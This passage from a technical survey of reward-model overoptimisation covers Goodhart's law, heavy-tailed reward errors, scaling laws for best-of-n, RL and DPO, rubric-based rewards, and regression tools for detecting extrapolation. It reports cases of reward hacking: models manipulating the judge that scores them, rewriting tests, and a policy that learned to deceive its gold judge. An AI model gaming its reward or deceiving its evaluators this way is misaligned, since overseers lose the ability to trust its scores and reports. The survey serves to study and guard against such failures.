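*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest form of the problem to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. The correction shrinks each score towards the average by the fraction above. This makes the forecast more accurate, but if all scores are equally noisy, their order doesn't change and the optimiser selects the same response. Shrinking improves the choice only when some scores are known to be noisier than others and are shrunk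 more.

### A true reward that levels off or reverses

The straight line in the earlier example failed because the true reward peaks at x = 7 and the data stop at 5, even though the line had no random error and used the right feature, the amount of detail in an answer. Gao and colleagues describe the same possibility for length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. They mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

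*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes two versions of this problem. In one, the same relationship holds everywhere but the model is too simple to capture it, usually because the missing terms are small where the data lie. In the other, the relationship changes outside the observed region. The paper's example is wind speed, which depends on height differently near the ground than above a certain layer of the atmosphere.

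The difference matters because only the first version can be detected in the data. In the detail example, the true gains from one demonstration to the next were 11, 9, 7 and 5, so anyone who knew the true rewards could have seen the gains shrinking and suspected a peak. If the gains had been a steady 8 up to x = 5 and then turned negative, no analysis of those five answers could have revealed the drop.

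Comparisons can hide how much better one answer is than another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person chooses the better answer 99.998% of the time when its true reward is 11 higher, and about 99.3% of the time when it is 5 higher. Distinguishing the two cases would take hundreds of repeated judgements of the same pair. In these experiments, researchers often label every pair by true reward without randomness, and then the labels contain no information about the size of the difference.

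The feeding robot is partly an example of this too. Tien and colleagues treat it as confusion about which features matter, but the true reward does depend on the spoon's position, and that dependence reverses at the mouth, where the data become sparse. The same mistake can be described as a reversal beyond the data or as reliance on a feature that matched the true reward only within the data.

### Errors with heavy tails

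The shrinkage formula assumes normal errors, which makes very large ones extremely rare. They are far more common in heavy-tailed distributions, such as that of financial returns, where the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty does not limit the average learned reward if that reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy. Some policy then has an arbitrarily high average learned reward and a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero.

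The construction uses a high threshold t and a target gain c. The policy stays almost unchanged, except that responses scoring above t now have a total probability of c/t. Each of them scores at least t, so together they add at least c to the average. Their contribution to the divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. With a heavy tail, these responses were not astronomically rare to begin with, so this contribution shrinks to zero as t rises.

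The table gives the divergence for c = 10 with a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, and a light tail, where it is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | Divergence in nats, heavy tail | Divergence in nats, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the bottom row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the starting policy 99,999 times in 100,000, and otherwise produces a response with an extremely high score. If the extreme scores come from errors and the true reward has a light tail, the policy's average learned reward rises by at least 10, but the policy is no better than the starting one. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that when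 errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Simple selection behaves similarly. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1 and kept only candidates whose score exceeded a rising threshold. With exponentially distributed errors, the average true reward of the kept candidates rises and then stays flat. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls back to the average of unselected candidates, because only an enormous error can reach a very high threshold, and whether a candidate's true reward is 0.2 or 0.9 then has almost no effect on whether it is kept. Even independent errors can therefore make the true reward fall from its peak if their tail is heavy enough.

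They derive a rough rule for how selective one can be with such errors. If the score and the true reward have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top 49% may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are very strict, but they apply to power-law errors, not to errors in general.

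Whether real reward models have heavy tails is much less clear. Kwa and colleagues used open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and found distributions that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched directly for inputs with extreme scores. The best scored 2.24, compared with a normal average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search could not cover every possible input, but it is good evidence against the catastrophic case for the model they searched.

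In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy-tailed rewards artificially by raising a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping their signs. They trained a language model on these rewards with a KL penalty and evaluated it with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. The stronger model's scores first rose and then collapsed. Raising scores to a power in this way preserves their order, so no test of pairwise accuracy could distinguish the altered reward from the original. Results were much more stable when the KL penalty was replaced with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in any response's probability more heavily.

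If real reward models are light-tailed, something else must explain why the true reward falls in practice. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on quality, so that the responses a reward overrates most tend to be bad. The proofs that optimisation gives good results all assume that errors are independent of quality, and they can fail if this assumption is weakened even slightly. In one of their examples, the score is exactly right for unusually good and unusually bad responses but noisy for ordinary ones. The errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, as selection gets stronger it ends up choosing ordinary responses, because large errors on ordinary responses are more common than exceptional responses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, selection can drive the true reward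 down without limit.

### Types of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail as a target. Regressional failures come from selecting noise along with the goal. Extremal failures come from moving to a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Causal failures come from acting on the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Adversarial failures require another agent with different goals who exploits the measure. The causes above match these types only roughly.

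| Cause | Closest type | True reward as optimisation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Feature that matched only in the data | Causal or extremal | Can fall far below the start |
| Selection of normal, independent errors | Regressional | Keeps rising, but by less than predicted |
| True reward that levels off or reverses | Extremal | Stalls or falls |
| Heavy-tailed, independent errors | Regressional, with heavier tails than the usual model | Can rise, then return to the starting average |

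The agent with the water glass is an example of causal failure, because it stills the water directly without getting any closer to the goal. The feeding robot is better described as an example of extremal failure, since it went to positions where the learned relationship was wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to extremal failure.

They did not expect adversarial failures in 2022, because the models they trained were not capable enough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases where more capable models have since manipulated the judge that scores them or rewritten the tests they are supposed to pass. In those cases, the reward's errors can no longer be measured in advance, because the policy may create new ones.

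### The optimiser chooses where to predict

*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Optimisation adds a difficulty that ordinary extrapolation doesn't have. A forecaster predicting next year's harvest may have to go outside the observed range of temperatures, but the weather doesn't depend on the errors in the forecaster's model. The model's predictions are about as likely to be too high as too low, and its average error is a reasonable guide to how well it will do. When a policy is trained on a learned reward, the reward's scores determine where it will be used next. Because the policy avoids points that the reward underrates, those errors mostly lead to missed opportunities. But training pushes the policy towards points that the reward overrates, and the push is stronger when the error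 is larger.

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes this concrete. A generator has three possible outputs.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned reward has a correlation of about 0.88 with quality over the generator's normal output. It scores A and B correctly, and they make up 98% of that output, but it overrates C, placing it just 0.02 above A. A single random output has an average quality of 0.74. Keeping the best-scoring of four raises this to 0.84, because the output kept is usually A rather than B. With 100 draws, C appears at least once 87% of the time and is selected whenever it does, so the average quality falls to 0.47.

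Everything in this example lies within the range of the data, and a larger random sample would confirm that the reward is accurate almost everywhere. Real policies have vastly more possible outputs. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation pushes policies towards regions that were rare in the reward's training data, where there were few examples to correct an overestimate. A safeguard can also be exploited if it is a learned model. Tien and colleagues penalised their robots for leaving the data, using a second network to estimate how far they had strayed. The policies performed even worse because they could now exploit the errors of both networks.

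## How far can a language model be optimised before the true reward falls?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far a language model could be optimised against a learned reward before the true reward fell. Most later measurements follow their design.

Tracking the decline with human judges would be very expensive, because people would have to grade new outputs at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large model, the gold reward model, in place of the true reward. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller learned rewards, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against each learned reward and scored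 the results with the gold model.

The starting policies were GPT-3 models already trained to imitate human-written answers. The researchers set the starting policy's average gold score to zero, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it.

One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small learned reward, was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado. The learned reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, and a regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

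### Two curves with a peak

On average, the gold score first rises and later falls. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula describes the curve for each method of optimisation:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

- R(d) is the average gold score after optimisation.
- d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy.
- α sets how fast the gold score rises at first.
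- β sets how strongly further optimisation cuts into the gain.

The values of α and β depend on the learned reward, and they differ between the two methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if gold scores are normally distributed, no policy can raise their average by more than √2 × d standard deviations. Even with a perfect reward, gains therefore grow at most in proportion to d, which is a good reason to use the square root. Aouad et al. also prove a second ceiling, set by the amount of preference data.

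The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, or d = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
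| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 2 times the peak distance | about 2.7 times the peak distance |
| KL divergence at that point | 4 times the peak's | about 7.4 times the peak's |

Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.16 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.0 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. With 60,000 draws the gold score is still 0.93. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws. With coefficients like these, best-of-n passes its peak fairly early but would need an impractical number of draws to do serious damage. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each training step starts from the policy that the last one produced.

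The only justification for the formulas is that they fitted and extrapolated better than the other shapes tried. The one for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small d.

### An extrapolation that worked

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, where the usual expression for the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. They then ran the experiment with n = 60,000, where the expression gives 11.00 − 1.00, or 10 nats. The gold scores followed the formula's curve, which was a true advance prediction because nobody had seen data beyond 6 nats when they chose it. For reinforcement learning, they could only fit the early part of existing curves and check the fit against the rest.

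This prediction outside the range of the data succeeded, but it was much easier than the ones a reward model has to make. It concerned one smooth average that depends on a single variable, d, which rose only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, although n rose 60-fold. The prediction also relied on gold scores for the first part of the curve, and a developer who had those would have much less need of a learned reward.

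The learned reward's score was harder to predict. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for it, and their fits were too low at large divergences. A developer who watches only that score therefore cannot tell when the true reward peaks or reliably forecast the score itself.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with the number of parameters, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every size, and β fell as the reward model grew. Because β is in the exponent of the peak distance, a small decrease in β moves the peak much further out. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats with a gold score of 1.36. If β falls to 0.4, the peak moves to about 20 nats and its gold score rises to 1.79.

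Gao and colleagues link α to the shrinkage described earlier, and β mostly to extremal failure. If this is right, larger reward models fail less badly outside their training data.

More data also helped, but only past a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while repeating the same comparisons four times in training made no difference. Past the threshold, larger reward models generally gained more from extra data, but they did not reach it noticeably earlier. The researchers caution that this last result contradicts some of their other internal findings.

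They also suspected that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whether their accuracy came from a larger model or from more training data. They found only weak evidence for this, and the robot experiments described earlier are a reason to doubt that it holds generally.

Policy size had little effect on when the gold score began to fall. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between learned and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy didn't exploit the reward's errors sooner, although one might expect a more capable policy to do so. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are very small by current standards.

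### Why a KL budget doesn't carry over

A peak in the true reward at, say, 10 nats of KL divergence is not a general safety limit. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning.

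KL divergence counts every change in the policy's probabilities, whether or not it affects quality. Switching from American to British spelling would increase the divergence but have little effect on either the learned or the true reward. A very small change that exploits a weakness in the learned reward could do great harm while barely increasing the divergence.

The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the learned reward's score. However, reinforcement learning needs a larger rise in the learned score to achieve the same early gains in the gold score, but its gold score peaks higher.

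The researchers also added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They note that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the learned reward and fit the policy directly to comparisons. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It rearranges the exact solution for penalised training to express a response's score as the penalty strength τ times the logarithm of the ratio of its trained probability to its starting probability, plus a constant shared by all responses to the same prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the policy can serve as its own reward model, and fitting its probabilities to the comparisons trains the reward model and the policy together.

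The true reward also peaks and then falls when models are trained with direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the divergence penalty. Their proxy for the true reward was the win rate, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one in the dataset. Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the models diverged further from their starting point. With a weak penalty, most runs did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, and further training made them worse.

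The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves surprisingly well, given that the methods involve no reinforcement learning. A simple parabola in d fitted about equally well, so these data support the general shape of the curve more than the particular formula.

Model size mattered more here than in the earlier experiments. The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, since in these methods a larger policy is also a larger reward model. The smaller models also relied more on length, a simple feature that is easy to extrapolate too far.

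### Scoring by rubric

Many developers now score open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric is more explicit than a single learned score, but the judge can still be wrong and the list can be incomplete.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on separate benchmarks using both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. On the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. On the training task, the reward reached about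 98%.

The table gives the stronger judge's scores, in percent, for three sizes of model.

| Parameters | Medical, peak | Medical, average over steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

With the same judges and training method, the largest model lost about 3 points on the medical task but 17 on the scientific one, so the harm from overoptimisation depends on the task as well as the judge.

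If the stronger judge scored every answer too low by the same amount, its whole curve would shift down, but this could not make the curve fall while the other rose. Errors that change with the policy could, and the two scores alone cannot rule them out. But the answers themselves point to a real decline. Late in the scientific run, every answer reached the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

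Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving a random 30–50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no single trick would always be rewarded. Leaving out 50% raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average scientific score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) instead rewrote the rubric to distinguish between several excellent and varied answers. This delayed the decline, whereas models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then deteriorated rapidly. The result suggests that the most useful comparisons are between answers as good as those optimisation will produce.

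### Closer to the frontier

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) comes closest to measuring this limit on a frontier model. Ye and Benton trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to write plans for experiments in AI alignment research. A second copy of Haiku graded the plans during training, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for a human expert.

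The expert's score rose and then began to fall within a few hundred steps. At its peak, it had risen about 7 points on a 100-point scale, or 39% of the 18-point gain from training directly on the expert's scores. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, trained in the same way to write short stories, achieved only 8% of the possible improvement. Even these gains require consulting the expert regularly and stopping training at the first decline. Runs that differed only in their random seed peaked at different times, so one run's peak is a poor guide to when to stop the next.

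A developer can also collect fresh judgements during training and refit the reward. The formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough estimate of the possible benefit. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward for each, and α and β stay the same. Each stage adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score, so the total is d(α − β log d + β log k), which is βd log k more than with a single stage. At the old peak distance, where the original gold score is βd, four stages would multiply that score by about 2.4. Gao and colleagues derived the formula for multiple stages but didn't test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

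Ye and Benton tested repeated refitting by retraining Haiku's grader on the expert's written feedback every 250 steps. The policy achieved the full improvement with a tenth as many expert judgements as direct training. Changing only the grader's instructions did not improve on the original grader. The study had just one or two runs per method, but it is good evidence that a decline under a fixed reward need not end progress.

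### When no decline appears

In several experiments the gold score never fell. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the outcome depended on the judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, when it reached 0.316.

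Three frontier models checked criteria that the judge had just begun to credit, as a test of what the policy was learning. Under the weak judge, the share that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65%. It rose by about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which agrees with the earlier finding that policy size makes little difference. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

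That apparent success for better judging disappears when the rubric is removed. On 78.4% of prompts, strong judges who compared whole answers without it preferred the model from before training, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so a rising score there cannot rule out a fault that rubrics share.

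Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to match its scores. When policies were trained against judges that scored answers immediately, the gold score eventually fell at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold score kept rising to the end of training. But when the researchers read the best-scoring policy's answers, they found it had learned to deceive the gold judge instead of doing what users asked. The same behaviour also fooled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where this 8-billion-parameter policy beat the baseline system at creative writing about 90% of the time.

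The judges' accuracy did not predict how well policies trained on them would do. Two reasoning judges of the same size agreed with the gold judge about equally well, scoring 85.1 and 85.9 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement. Policies trained on the first judge fell in gold score, while those trained on the second rose to very high gold scores. The main difference between the judges was that the second had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. It may have picked up the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, in which case optimising against the second judge would also exploit the gold judge.

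A policy may never find some faults in a reward. *Checking the Checkers* tested judges that had been deliberately given eight biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A flat or rising curve can therefore mean that the reward is sound, that training stopped before the policy found the fault, or that the gold judge has the same fault.

### What the gold score can't show

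A gold reward model is itself a learned model. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment measures only the gap between the learned reward and the gold one, not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. The two reward models may also make correlated errors, and the experiment can't detect an error they share. For both reasons, the true reward could peak earlier than the gold score. Ye and Benton found that even training directly on their expert's scores made the outputs lose their variety if it went on too long, and they had to decide by hand where to stop.

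The curves also don't show whether a policy surpasses the best human demonstration. Zero on the gold scale is the average score of a starting policy's answers, and Gao and colleagues don't mark where the best human answer would fall. If the peak is 1.4 standard deviations above zero, the policy surpasses the best human answer before declining if that answer is at 1, but never reaches it if it is at 2. Rafailov and colleagues compare their models with human writing, but they use ordinary Reddit summaries, which are easy to beat.

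In nearly all these experiments, the model standing in for the true reward was also larger or more capable than the policy it scored. The closest to an exception is Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter policy, which was the same size as its gold model. The experiments therefore measured the peaks with a judge competent enough to detect the decline.

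## What does regression theory say about predicting outside the data?

If no judge can recognise the decline, a developer has to know beforehand how far to trust a prediction. Statisticians have long studied this problem in regression, which fits a function to measured data. Many of their tools use only the inputs to measure how far a new point lies from the data, so they work even where nobody can measure the true reward.

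### Leverage and the prediction interval

For a straight line fitted to n data points, the leverage of a point x is:

h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

- x̄ is the average of the x values in the data.
- Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² adds up the squared distances of the data points from that average, so it is larger when the data are more spread out.

Leverage is lowest at the centre of the data, where it equals 1/n, and grows with the square of the distance from there. It also sets the width of the prediction interval, the range that should contain a new observation with a stated probability. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives a formula that amounts to:

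ŷ ± t × √(MSE × (1 + h(x)))

- ŷ is the line's prediction at x.
- MSE is the sum of the line's squared errors on the data, divided by n − 2.
- t is a multiplier that allows for having estimated the error from few points. For five points and a 95% interval it is 3.18.

In the example of answers with varying detail, the line 7 + 8x was fitted to five answers at x = 1 to 5. These x values average 3, and their squared distances from 3 sum to 10, so the leverage is 0.2 + (x − 3)²/10. The squared errors sum to 14, so the MSE is 14/3, or about 4.67.

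| x | Leverage | Line's prediction | 95% interval | True reward | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 31 | 23.5 to 38.5 | 33 | yes |
| 5 | 0.6 | 47 | 38.3 to 55.7 | 45 | yes |
| 6 | 1.1 | 55 | 45.0 to 65.0 | 48 | yes |
| 7 | 1.8 | 63 | 51.5 to 74.5 | 49 | no |
| 10 | 5.1 | 87 | 70.0 to 104.0 | 40 | no |

At x = 10 the interval is more than twice as wide as at the centre, and it still misses the true reward by 30. The interval accounts for random error in the five rewards and the resulting uncertainty about the line's height and slope, but not for the possibility that the true relationship is not a line. Penn State therefore lists linearity among the conditions for using the formula, along with staying within the scope of the model. *Additional material*, from a statistics course at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, calls continuing a line past the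 data an "un-testable assumption".

More data of the same kind would make the interval more misleading. With 1,000 answers at each of the five levels of detail and the same rewards as before, the interval at x = 10 would shrink to about 87 ± 3.3. The extra answers help determine which line fits best, but they provide no evidence about what happens after x = 5.

Optimising the lower end of the interval instead of the prediction is more cautious, but it doesn't help much either. The interval's half-width never grows by more than about 2.2 per unit of x, while the line rises by 8, so the lower end also rises without limit and optimising it would go just as far wrong.

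### How much depends on the choice of model

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) examines this problem in political science, where researchers often ask what would have happened under different conditions. A model fitted to data on US presidential approval can roughly estimate how approval changes if inflation rises by 2 percentage points. The model will also return an estimate for a rise of 200 points, with a wider interval, although nothing in the data supports it.

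They call an answer model-dependent if two models that fit the data about equally well give different predictions, and they prove a limit on how different these can be:

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − x*| + |g₁(x*) − g₂(x*)|

- g₁ and g₂ are the two models' predictions.
- x* is the centre of the data, where the models nearly agree.
- L₁ and L₂ are the steepest slopes of the two models.

The bound holds because each prediction can change by at most its steepest slope times the distance between x* and x. In the worst case, one prediction rises and the other falls, so the two changes add up.

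For the straight line and the true parabola, the centre is x = 3, where they differ by 2. The line's slope is 8, and the parabola's steepest slope between 1 and 10 is 12. At x = 10, which is 7 from the centre, the limit is therefore (8 + 12) × 7 + 2 = 142, while the actual disagreement is 47. The limit is loose. Its growth with distance shows that the data constrain the answer less and less, but doesn't prove that two particular models disagree more.

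King and Zeng conclude that looking for a better model is futile without better data, better theory or a different question. Far from the data, there are no observations to compare the models with.

### New combinations of familiar values

Leverage can also detect combination extrapolation, which statisticians call hidden extrapolation because each variable looks normal on its own. The general formula is h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where X is a table with one row per data point and one column per variable, plus a column of ones, and x is a vector of the new point's values in the same order, including the 1. The term (XᵀX)⁻¹ accounts for how the variables move together.

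Suppose detail and caution have a correlation of 0.9 across 100 answers, so detailed answers are usually cautious. An answer two standard deviations above average on both has a leverage of 0.05, while one that is two above average in detail and two below in caution has a leverage of 0.82. Checking each variable separately would treat the two answers as equally unusual.

An optimiser readily finds such points. Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, fitted a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten measurements per patient. They then searched for the measurements that gave the highest prediction, keeping each within its observed range. The result had a leverage of 8.62, compared with at most 0.18 among the patients. It combined high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol,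 which is impossible because LDL is part of the total. The prediction interval there is only about three times as wide as for the most unusual real patient, so the interval alone would hardly have suggested that no such patient could exist.

Staying close to the data sometimes barely worsens the predicted result. Ash and colleagues also trained a neural network on 6,253 production runs of steel parts and searched for the settings least likely to cause defects. When they limited the search to combinations of settings like those in the data, the predicted quality was almost the same as in an unlimited search, and the settings were much more reasonable. They set the limit with a measure related to leverage that also works when there are more variables than data points. In simulations with 100 variables and few data points, however, this measure missed many of the extrapolated points.

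### The convex hull test and its limits

*Characterizing the Domain of a Regression Model* (Brooks, Carroll and Verdini, 1988) compares the convex hull of the data with other estimates of where a regression model applies and gives a simple procedure for classifying new points.

Constructing the hull takes far too long with many variables, but King and Zeng showed that it isn't necessary for checking whether a point is inside. A point is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of data points, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can determine in seconds whether such weights exist.

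King and Zeng applied the test to a widely studied question in political science, how democracy affects a country. They took 5,814 records, each describing one country in one year, and switched every full democracy to an autocracy and vice versa. Only 28.4% of the altered records fell inside the hull. An autocratic Poland in 1990 was inside because the data included autocracies that otherwise resembled it, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 was outside. Critics later proposed less restrictive measures that rely on further assumptions about the data. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, accept that their test may be too conservative if those assumptions are true, but point out that researchers usually can't be certain of them.

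The hull test worked there because the data had only a few variables. In high dimensions, almost no new point passes it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) attributes this to volume concentrating near the boundary of a high-dimensional shape. In a 768-dimensional ball, for instance, more than 99.9% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius, which leaves very little interior where a new point could fall.

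*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* cites a theorem that if points are drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, a new point will probably be inside the convex hull of the data only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d data points. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points. For 768, the smallest representation in the reward models mentioned earlier, it is more than 10^112. These figures are rough because the theorem describes the limit of very large d, but no dataset will come close to 10^112 points.

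The test also fails in the compressed space that a trained network maps its inputs into. The same paper checked this with an image network that represents each picture with 512 numbers. Using only 10 of those numbers, 90% of new ImageNet pictures were inside the hull of about a million training pictures. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30, although networks classify these new pictures well.

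Distance from the data may still be informative when a yes-or-no test is not. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds test images outside the hull, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". In addition to the hull test, King and Zeng recommend a graded measure of the distance between two points. It divides their difference on each variable by that variable's range, then averages the results. Ecologists have developed dissimilarity indices for the same purpose.

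For text, distance between learned representations is probably more useful than distance between words. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses its meaning, while two answers with no words in common can mean the same thing. But a reward model's representation mostly preserves what helped it predict preferences in its training data. Robometer, the reward model that scored opening the wrong drawer almost as highly as opening the right one, may well represent the two attempts almost identically. If so, measuring distance in that representation would not reveal the mistake.

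### How different models continue past the data

Outside the data, a prediction depends mostly on the type of model. The next table shows five ways of fitting the same five answers. It also shows what each fit would predict at x = 10 if the reward measured at x = 3 had been 34 instead of 33, which indicates how sensitive the fit is. The true reward at x = 10 is 40.

| Model | Prediction at x = 10 | With the error at x = 3 | What an optimiser does, given the error |
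|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 87 | 87.2 | Raises x without limit |
| Parabola | 40 | 33.5 | Stops at x = 6.5, true reward 48.75 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 40 | 580 | Raises x without limit |
| Decision tree, one group per answer | 45 | 45 | Finds every x above 4.5 equally good |
| Straight segments joining the answers, with the last one extended | 70 | 70 | Raises x without limit |

The parabola does best only because the true function is a parabola. Without the error, the fourth-degree polynomial would also recover the true function exactly, but an error of 1 in a single reward changes its prediction at x = 10 by 540. If the error had gone the other way, the prediction would be −500 and the optimiser would stop just past x = 5. High powers of x grow so fast that a tiny error inside the data can dominate the predictions outside it.

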